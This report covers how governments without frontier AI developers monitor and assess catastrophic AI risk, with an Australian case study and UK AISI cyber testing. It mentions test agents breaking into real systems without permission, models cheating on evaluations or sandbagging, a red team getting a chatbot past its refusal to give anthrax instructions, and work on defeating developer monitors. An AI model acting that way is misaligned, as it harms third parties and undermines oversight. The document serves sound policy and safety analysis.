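# How governments without frontier AI developers manage catastrophic AI risk

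## Which governments this concerns and how the risk reaches them

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, while people in almost every country use them or are affected by them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many kinds of task) that is at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and its home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. A non-frontier state is one where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Its hospitals, banks and ministries may rely on frontier models, but developers don't need its permission to train them.

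Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties, the breakdown of essential systems or a lasting loss of human control. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

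That definition only partly suits foreign governments. It does not limit where the victims live, so deaths in Lima count as much as deaths in Los Angeles. But it excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government and, because it requires a "single incident", damage that builds up over many small attacks. Its threshold of a billion dollars is a loss Germany could absorb but more than a year's national income for some island states.

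### Which states count

Writers on AI policy often call the better-placed non-frontier states middle powers, a term that scholars of international relations have never agreed how to define. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a government describes itself. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy, uses it for most advanced economies other than the United States and China, including Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have a market, regional influence or a record of rule-making that gives them some leverage over how companies deploy models. The paper rejects wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria,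 which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI developers in the sample. The twenty jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Most states are not on the list and have less to bargain with, though the same models reach them.

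Schwab and colleagues decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer using the threshold in SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their sample includes a jurisdiction if, according to published third-party estimates as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold.

France is the obvious place to try the test. Tom's Hardware, in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported in October 2026 that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, as the best model from outside the United States and China. A standard rule of thumb gives a rough figure for its training compute:

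operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token the model spends about two operations per parameter on making a prediction and about four more on working out how to correct itself, hence the six. Large 4 has a mixture-of-experts design, which switches on only part of the model for any given token, so only the active parameters enter the sum. Tom's Hardware puts these at 49 to 52 billion. The number of training tokens is an assumption: 30 trillion, a plausible figure for a model of this class. At the lower parameter count the sum is

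6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 9 × 10^24

or roughly a tenth of the Californian line. The 52 billion that Mistral (2026) lists on its own model page moves the result only to 9.4 × 10^24. To reach 10^26 the company would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens.

The hardware allows a crude check of this estimate. The Czech trade site Computertrends reports in *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip sustains about 10^15 operations a second (again an assumption), the cluster would need about a month for the estimated run and about ten months, running continuously, to reach 10^26 operations. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, but the formula as used here covers only the initial run. Those stages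 would have to use about ten times as much computing as the initial run for Large 4 to exceed the threshold.

France therefore counts as a non-frontier state by a wide margin. The same calculation, with the same guess about tokens, gives a more awkward result for three Chinese models that scored higher than Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's general index. All three are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters.

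| Model | Developer's country | Index score | Active parameters | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 38 | 49–52 billion | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | 40 billion | 0.7 × 10^25 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | 42 billion | 0.8 × 10^25 |

On these figures, the Chinese models also fall below the 10^26 line. The table does not rule out that China has crossed it, because the true token counts may differ a good deal and Chinese companies may have larger models whose weights they have not released. But Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from parameter counts, hardware and benchmark scores, also has no Chinese model above 3.6 × 10^25 in its list of large models, which runs to about mid-2025. Nobody concludes from this that China is a non-frontier state. People seem to use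 the compute line to check a judgement they reach on other grounds, mainly by looking at who builds the strongest models.

The line is also fixed, while the number of models above it is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to cross it was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025. If trends hold, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A future Mistral model could therefore make France a frontier state by this definition without bringing the company any closer to the leading developers. California has partly addressed this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition still fits.

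The same question applies to Canada on a smaller scale. Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models there, and Schwab and colleagues treat Canada, like France, as a borderline case that falls below the threshold based on estimated compute.

Britain is harder to classify, and more compute estimates would not settle the question. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is based in London, and its parent company, Alphabet, is based in California. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, only the judgement that each probably took more than 10^25 operations. Even if a recent Gemini model did cross 10^26, whether Britain hosts a frontier developer would depend on whether "developer" means the laboratory or its parent company. Schwab and colleagues keep Britain among their twenty, and the case for doing so is practical. British law governs the laboratory's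 staff and premises, but an American company owns the models and can decide where to train them and when to release them. The British government has closer contact with frontier research than any other in the sample. But it lacks final authority over a frontier model, so for the purpose of catastrophic risk it belongs with the non-frontier states.

### How the harm arrives

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts, groups the dangers by cause. A summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as those to the labour market. A government that builds no frontier models also needs to know how the harm crosses its border and who could have stopped it on the way. Harm can arrive by four main routes.

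The most familiar route is misuse. An attacker gets help from a model to break into a power grid or make a pathogen more dangerous, and the attacker, the model's developer and the victims may be in three different countries. Schwab and colleagues single out one form of misuse, which they call CBRN uplift, where an advanced system significantly increases someone's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer designs the safeguards against misuse, which are trained refusals and filters that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. The victims' government has no say in their design.

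Safeguards differ widely between models. In one of Artificial Analysis's security tests, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, with both declining tasks, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79% and Mistral Large 4 scored 82%. These results suggest that a determined attacker can get around the American companies' refusals by choosing another model, although a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because defenders need this skill as much as attackers do. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall the copies.

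AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using the internet, can also cause harm that no human attacker intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers around the world. If they had broken into a hospital network in Peru instead, the Peruvian authorities would have faced an intruder that no person had sent, and OpenAI's staff in San Francisco would have been best able to identify it.

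This was not an isolated case. Schwab and colleagues note that two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, all published accounts in July 2026 of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. None of the incidents was catastrophic, and although they show that this route exists, they don't establish how much damage could result from it.

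In each of these cases the operators could still switch the agents off. Schwab and colleagues use "loss of control" for systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or get around human oversight, or that improve themselves in repeated cycles. Loss of control is the least documented of the four routes, since no such event has happened on a catastrophic scale, and experts disagree about how likely one is. It is also the route on which a non-frontier state has the fewest chances to intervene. Most of its legal powers apply only once a company offers a product on its market, but a model can escape control before that, while its developer is still using it internally. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk from internal use and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, but a government elsewhere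 may not know that such a model exists.

The last route is a country's lack of access to the strongest models. Leicht argues that the safety of middle powers will depend on access to the best foreign defensive systems. As AI becomes a military matter, he reasons, the strongest models may end up in state-run projects whose owners are reluctant to share them. He points to American policy writing that questions sharing even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He conceded that the obvious security uses of AI had yet to appear when he wrote, but they have appeared since, which strengthens his premise. Lack of access harms a country indirectly, by making every attack that comes by the other routes worse, because its defenders have weaker tools than the attackers.

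Access can fail without any government cutting it off. A security team that relies on the models with near-zero scores above may meet a refusal in the middle of an emergency. Computertrends reports Mistral's argument that refusals by the provider can block legitimate research on vulnerabilities, and that losing a model's capabilities during an incident can itself be a security risk. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative, and that alternative is only a partial substitute. On a second test in the same set, where Astra did attempt the work, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. Leicht doubts that open-weight models can fill the gap for long. He expects governments to discourage the release of the most powerful ones, and he notes that even a free model needs a great deal of computing infrastructure to run well.

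### Three aims, and the decisions out of reach

A non-frontier state concerned about these risks may have any of three aims, which policy papers often conflate. It may want to make a catastrophe less likely anywhere in the world, which means changing what developers or their home governments do. It may want to limit the damage at home by building resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Or it may want to keep its own territory from contributing to a catastrophe elsewhere.

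Preventing a catastrophe at its source would protect everyone, but a government with no frontier developer can only persuade, bargain or supply evidence, and it will rarely be able to tell whether it made a difference. It has much more control over its own resilience. Backup systems for a payments network, for example, are useful whether an attack comes from a criminal using a Chinese model or from a stray American AI agent. But they would do little against a lasting loss of human control, from which recovery is by definition impossible.

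The aim of keeping one's own territory from contributing to catastrophic AI risk gets too little attention, because the label "non-frontier" suggests that nothing at home is dangerous. A French developer has promised open weights for a model with the top score on a demanding security test. Leicht observes that the Netherlands and Taiwan hold strategic positions in the AI chip supply chain. Other states host data centres where foreign companies could train models or run agents, or laboratories where people could use a model's biological advice to produce a physical sample. Even a safety programme can create risk, as the nineteen events in the British institute's own tests show.

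The aims can also conflict. A European government that wants defensive tools no foreign company can withdraw has good reason to welcome Mistral's open weights, but if it also wants to keep its territory from contributing to attacks elsewhere, it has to consider that attackers can download them too. Mistral responded by letting security firms, trusted partners and state institutions test a version with reduced moderation before the planned release of the weights. This gives the state a chance to find problems early, but the conflict remains because attackers and defenders have the same model after release.

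Whichever aim a government chooses, some decisions remain outside its control. It cannot halt a training run in another country or set the level of danger at which a developer must stop. It has no say in whether a foreign company publishes a model's weights, and it cannot force that company to keep serving the country's hospitals or cyber-defence agency. A state can tax sales on its territory and fine a firm that has assets there, so Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that these states must govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. But those powers apply to the sale and use of a model, so if the European Union orders a model off its market, the model will keep running everywhere else. Most of the others have fewer legal powers, and half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding rule on general-purpose AI in force.

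Home governments have the legal authority to do more but have used little of it. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and report incidents, but they can start a training run of any size without asking the state. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law allows officials to pass incident reports on to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, though it does not mention foreign governments.

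## Monitoring AI capabilities and assessing national risk

A government that doesn't control a frontier model can still find out what the model can do and how that affects its own country. Officials gather developers' reports, independent test results and records of real incidents, then pick out the findings that matter nationally. They make an agency responsible for each risk, warn the people who can act, and revise the warning when the evidence changes. Australia is a useful example because it has no frontier developer, started this work late and has had to release some of its internal planning under freedom-of-information law.

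### Collecting the evidence

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Australia had none in August 2025. In *Horizon 2*, a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, Good Ancestors (2025) complained that Australia and Kenya were the only members of the international network of such institutes without one. The charity, which campaigns on AI policy, said this left Australia relying on evaluations by foreign institutes and AI companies.

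The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Ministerial briefings in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describe it as a branch of the department with four teams. One team tracks new capabilities and the harm that AI does in use, and another tests models. A third advises regulators and works with outside experts and the intelligence agencies. The fourth handles requests from the rest of government and follows up on whether agencies have acted. The Institute has no statutory powers or enforcement role. It also does not advise the public directly, since a separate body, the National AI Centre, turns its findings into guidance for businesses.

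The briefings give the Institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year. *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report on a Senate hearing for the news agency AAP, puts the first financial year's funding at only A$3.5 million. It gives the budget of Britain's institute as $120 million a year and Canada's as $50 million over five years. If all these are Australian dollars, Australia spends on average about three-quarters as much as Canada and a sixteenth as much as Britain. That is probably enough to read other institutes' work closely and run some tests, but nowhere near enough to repeat the British programme. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) argues for $100 million a year, which she compares with a federal budget of $735 billion.

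The briefings say the department would recruit technical experts first and have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026, but they give no headcount. The government appointed Kate Conroy, who led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, as general manager for AI governance, and the Institute was still hiring when senators asked about it a few weeks later.

Australia's AI Safety Institute has published little so far. Its website describes joint exercises with other countries' institutes on how to test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether agents leak data or enable fraud and cyberattacks. It does not describe any evaluation of a frontier model that the Institute ran alone.

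Incident data may be the weakest part of the collection. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which used Australia as its trial case, found no documented government use of AI incident databases, although public ones exist. Developers decide what to test and what to publish, so a government that relies only on their reports will miss harms that nobody thought to test for. The Institute's first team is meant to close this gap.

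### Judging what matters for the country

A test result shows what a model can do under certain conditions. To judge national risk, officials also need to know which domestic systems are exposed, how likely an attack or failure is, and how much harm would follow. Australia's exposure to foreign software became clear in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted its banks, airlines, police and telecommunications. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* cites losses of more than A$1 billion. The outage did not involve AI, but a failure in a widely used foreign AI service could spread in the same way.

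Some governments use a national risk assessment to rate all their major hazards, such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, on common scales of likelihood and impact. Australia has no such assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The article describes an attempt to apply Britain's method to AI in Australia, in which 78 to 93 percent of experts called current government measures inadequate.

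The figures come from the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, which Good Ancestors published in August 2025. It surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security or law. For each of five threats, they rated the adequacy of government measures, the likelihood of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and the severity of the harm if it happened. Good Ancestors set out the results in its cyber security submission:

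| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely (55% chance or more) | At least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses, if it happens | Over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do a task badly and hide it | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
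| Wider access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control by a developer | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

*Each figure is the share of experts who gave that rating.*

The experts expected less damage from the threats that most of them thought likely. Incompetent agents ranked highest for likelihood but near the bottom for severity, while loss of control was the reverse. The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, meaning help with a cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction. According to The Strategist, the group estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance of at least moderate harm from such access within five years, and 10 to 20 percent for loss of control.

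Those probabilities are less alarming than they sound because the threshold for "moderate" harm is low: more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in losses. The CrowdStrike outage cost at least fifty times that amount. A 40 percent chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore compatible with a much smaller chance of a catastrophe, and the survey had no direct question about the probability of a catastrophe.

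*As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, says the surveyed experts came from top universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither it nor the submission explains how the organisers chose them or how many people they approached. Good Ancestors helps run Australians for AI Safety, which had campaigned earlier that year for a safety institute and an AI Act (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*). People who already worry about AI are more likely to answer such a survey, and the organisers could use the result in their campaign. If all 64 experts answered every question, the difference between 78 and 93 percent is about ten people. The ratings also predate the Institute and everything the government has done since, so they cannot show whether today's measures are adequate.

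A larger survey of 272 experts, run by the University of Queensland with the research group MIT FutureTech, produced broadly similar findings about the risks. The university's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the experts saw AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they assign primary responsibility to frontier developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, and see users and the public as the most exposed. The two surveys are not fully independent, since a researcher from MIT FutureTech contributed to the smaller Australian one.

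According to an article in The Strategist, loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence when measured against the British national risk assessment, and all five AI threats exceed a terrorist attack on public transport. The comparison is shaky because the British ratings come from a government process, while the AI ratings are the opinions of 64 outsiders. Britain itself did not rate AI this way when it first included AI in its public assessment. The 2023 National Risk Register listed AI among the chronic risks, which wear a country down over time, and left it off the chart of likelihood and impact that includes pandemics and terrorist attacks. A country with a well-developed risk assessment can therefore still lack an official estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

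### Giving each risk an owner

According to The Strategist, Australia's medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and its aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. This gap may be the survey's most useful finding, though it can be identified without a poll. If no agency is responsible for a warning, it can circulate for months without anyone having to act on it.

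The Institute fills part of this gap. According to its briefings, it will track how responsible agencies mitigate risks and help ensure no risk is overlooked. But it can only point out when an agency does nothing, and it has no power to appoint a responsible agency where there is none.

Cyber security has the clearest chain of responsibility. The Department of Home Affairs (2026) warned government bodies in a policy advisory that frontier AI turns old systems and known flaws into a "vulnerability storm". According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, the advisory tells each body to confirm which executives are accountable for cyber risk and to find and fix its material gaps. The Institute's website lists technical partners, including the national science agency CSIRO, but does not say who would lead on biological misuse or loss of control.

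### Issuing warnings and revising them

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issues warnings to the wider economy. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The directorate published an advisory two days later. It had little evidence beyond the company's own account, and it attributed to Anthropic the claim that the model had found flaws that had survived decades of human review. The advice would have been sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to face the internet, divide their networks into segments and install patches every day, including those for minor flaws, because attackers can chain minor flaws together.

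The British evaluation followed on 13 April, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How Mythos-class AI is changing the cyber security risk*. The Australian Signals Directorate used the evaluation for a second advisory on 30 April. In some of the British runs, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, but nobody was defending that network, and the model often got stuck at the barriers between office computers and industrial equipment. The second limit matters most for an Australian water company, because it suggests that segmentation still works. The advisory therefore tells organisations to assume that an attacker will get in and to restrict how far the attacker can move. It also cites Mozilla's report that the model found 271 flaws fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser, and advises organisations to use AI to find flaws in their own software.

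Australian organisations received advice based on testing 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, though no Australian agency appears to have tested the model itself. This arrangement is cheap and fairly quick, but it depends on Britain having access to the model and choosing to publish its results. Without the British evaluation, the directorate would have had to rely mainly on claims by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which was using the model. Other governments responded to the same news. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April, and NCSC New Zealand published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April. Both are guidance for organisations and are much narrower than a national risk assessment.

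By mid-July the Australian Signals Directorate had added a third update, on harnesses, the software around a model that plans the work, gives the model tools, checks its output and coordinates several models at once. The directorate reports that mid-tier models in a good harness can find flaws as well as the best frontier models, and concludes that organisations do not need the most advanced models to defend themselves.

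This is good news for a country worried about losing access to frontier models, though the directorate acknowledges that attackers can build harnesses too. The claim warrants some caution, because the directorate took advice on the update from Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the update describes harnesses from all four. The update also cites benchmark results but does not report a trial in Australian organisations.

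On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate followed with guidance for boards, which also covers the risk of relying on AI providers under foreign ownership or control. The basic advice has changed little since April, but the revisions changed the reasoning behind it, particularly the view of how soon ordinary attackers would have these capabilities. The second advisory had already warned that defenders could no longer assume a lag of "many months", because researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws.

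### How much warning time there is

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long ones.

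A planner can turn this into dates with simple addition:

date of free availability ≈ date the closed model appeared + lag

For a capability that a closed model first showed in April 2026, the sum gives:

April + 4 months = August 2026

April + 7 months = November 2026

The lag measured in 2025 would have put the window between October 2026 and February 2027. Defenders have therefore lost two months at the early end and three at the late end.

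They cannot use the whole of the lag, because testing a model and writing the advice takes time:

usable warning time = lag − time taken to test, assess and warn

The early end of the window was 7 August, 122 days after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. The Australian advisory that drew on the British evaluation came out 23 days after the announcement, leaving 99 days. A company that updates its industrial control systems once a quarter would have had one scheduled chance to act on it. If the capability arrived only on 7 November, the company would have had 191 days and two chances.

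The lag is estimated from a few models, and the actual warning time could be shorter. The British institute did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly, and an attacker with a better harness might do more with them. Price will not deter attackers much. The institute estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

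The institute says, however, that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps it saw in April from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The worked example starts in April, so if those two models improved by an unusual amount, open models could need longer than seven months to catch up.

The institute is equally firm that nobody can infer other capabilities from its cyber results. A health ministry should not use August to November as its estimate of when expert help with pathogens will become freely available. Broader measures give similar lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months. A ministry planning for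 a biological attack still needs the figure for biology, because an average over many skills can hide a large gap in one of them.

The early end of the window has now passed. The strongest evidence comes from a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. This suggests, but does not prove, that the capabilities Mythos Preview had in April were not freely available by the early end of the window. American developers have released stronger models since April, so K3 could be far behind the current leaders and still be close to Mythos Preview.

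The window runs until November, but a cyber agency in a non-frontier state would do better to plan for the early date, since an organisation loses very little by patching its systems three months before it has to.

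## Testing frontier models in government institutes

The Australian advisory of 30 April drew on tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated networks. Few governments can run such tests, because this requires specialists who can build realistic tasks and a developer willing to share a model that the public may never get to use.

### How an evaluation works

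Testers start with a specific threat, because nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous in general. They turn the threat into a question with an observable answer. For cyberattacks, AISI has mostly asked whether a model that already has access to part of a small company's network can take over the rest without human help.

They then build tasks that stand in for the threat. The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests only one skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an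 attack from start to finish.

The developer supplies the model, usually under a voluntary agreement. Testers connect it to software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, and they cap the amount of text it can process. This cap strongly affects the score. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, but 100 million on its cyber ranges, where Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit. A model that fails under a small cap may succeed for an attacker who lets it process more text.

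Testers turn off the developer's filters to learn what a model can do. They also test the model with its safeguards on, trying to defeat them to learn what an outsider could get it to do. AISI's red team, a group that plays the attacker, does this second kind of testing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes the team getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax after it had refused.

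Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a model can reach the right answer in a way the testers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

Comparing models with people makes their scores easier to interpret outside the laboratory. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the longest task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

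In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by almost 6, so the revision matters a lot for planning defences. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the limits of the newest models.

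Finally, the institute reports to the developer, which can fix flaws, and to its own government. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which turns the results into advice for businesses. AISI also sometimes writes to the prime minister. In a November 2026 letter to Andy Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

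### What each level of access reveals

An institute that has only the public version of a model has the same access as any other customer. It can check whether the safeguards hold, and whether they hold as well in Portuguese or Tamil as in English, but it can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. The public version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the Artificial Analysis security test described earlier, where it declined tasks, and a government that had seen only that score might have concluded that Astra was harmless. AISI found that, with the safeguards off, Astra could take over a hardened company network in every run that it finished.

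Access to a model before its release mainly gives testers time. The developer can fix a flaw before attackers find it, and a cyber agency can prepare its advice. But developers keep changing a model until they release it, and sometimes afterwards, so the early version may be weaker than the one people eventually use. Early access can also teach testers how a product is built. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, studied ChatGPT Agent before release and then attacked the released product. Its staff found two previously unknown flaws, which they first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time.

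If the developer also reduces the safeguards, testers can measure the model's underlying ability. A national risk assessment needs this measurement because safeguards can fail, someone can steal a model's weights, and a rival may soon release an open-weight model of similar strength. However, the measurement overstates what an ordinary user can do with the model today.

The deepest level is access to internal information, such as the company's test results, its training methods and its records of how models behave when its staff use them. AISI has some of this access, as shown by its July 2026 report on its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies run on their own systems. Without such access, an outsider has little chance of assessing loss of control before release, because the model may not be available outside the company and the evidence of trouble would be in the company's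 logs.

Testers also want internal information because a model might deliberately do badly on a test. AISI ran an exercise in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting this.

### Britain's institute and its network tests

The British government set up AISI in November 2023. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the government had put £360 million into it. The Mint opinion article *AI oversight* gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million. That is about £660,000 per member of staff, but AISI also needs a great deal of computing and funds research elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October.

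The government has not given AISI legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that changing this would take legislation. AISI depends on the goodwill of developers and the US government, and it lost some of its early access to models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

AISI's best-known test is a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that runs from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

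It is tempting to say that the newer version was twice as good. Ten attempts can't establish that. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of finishing any one attempt. The usual 95 percent interval for p leaves out the values that would make the observed result very unlikely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, its two ends satisfy

P(3 or more successes, if p = 0.07) ≈ 0.025

P(3 or fewer successes, if p = 0.65) ≈ 0.025

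so the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The interval for 6 in 10 runs from 26 to 88 percent, and the two overlap for most of their length.

Overlapping intervals do not settle the matter, so it is worth comparing the versions directly. Between them they finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally able, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be as likely as any other 9 to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 from 20, and 31,060 of them give the newer version six or more:

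31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.18

If the two models were equally good, the newer one would still come out this far ahead almost one time in five. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

Other evidence indicates that the newer version of Mythos Preview was probably stronger. It was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes an early version, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners. GPT-5.5 and the early version each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Governments that read only the April result learned about a weaker model than the one in use.

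Neither range had anyone defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI staff predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December AISI announced that two had solved it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

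| Range | Model | Attempts finished | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
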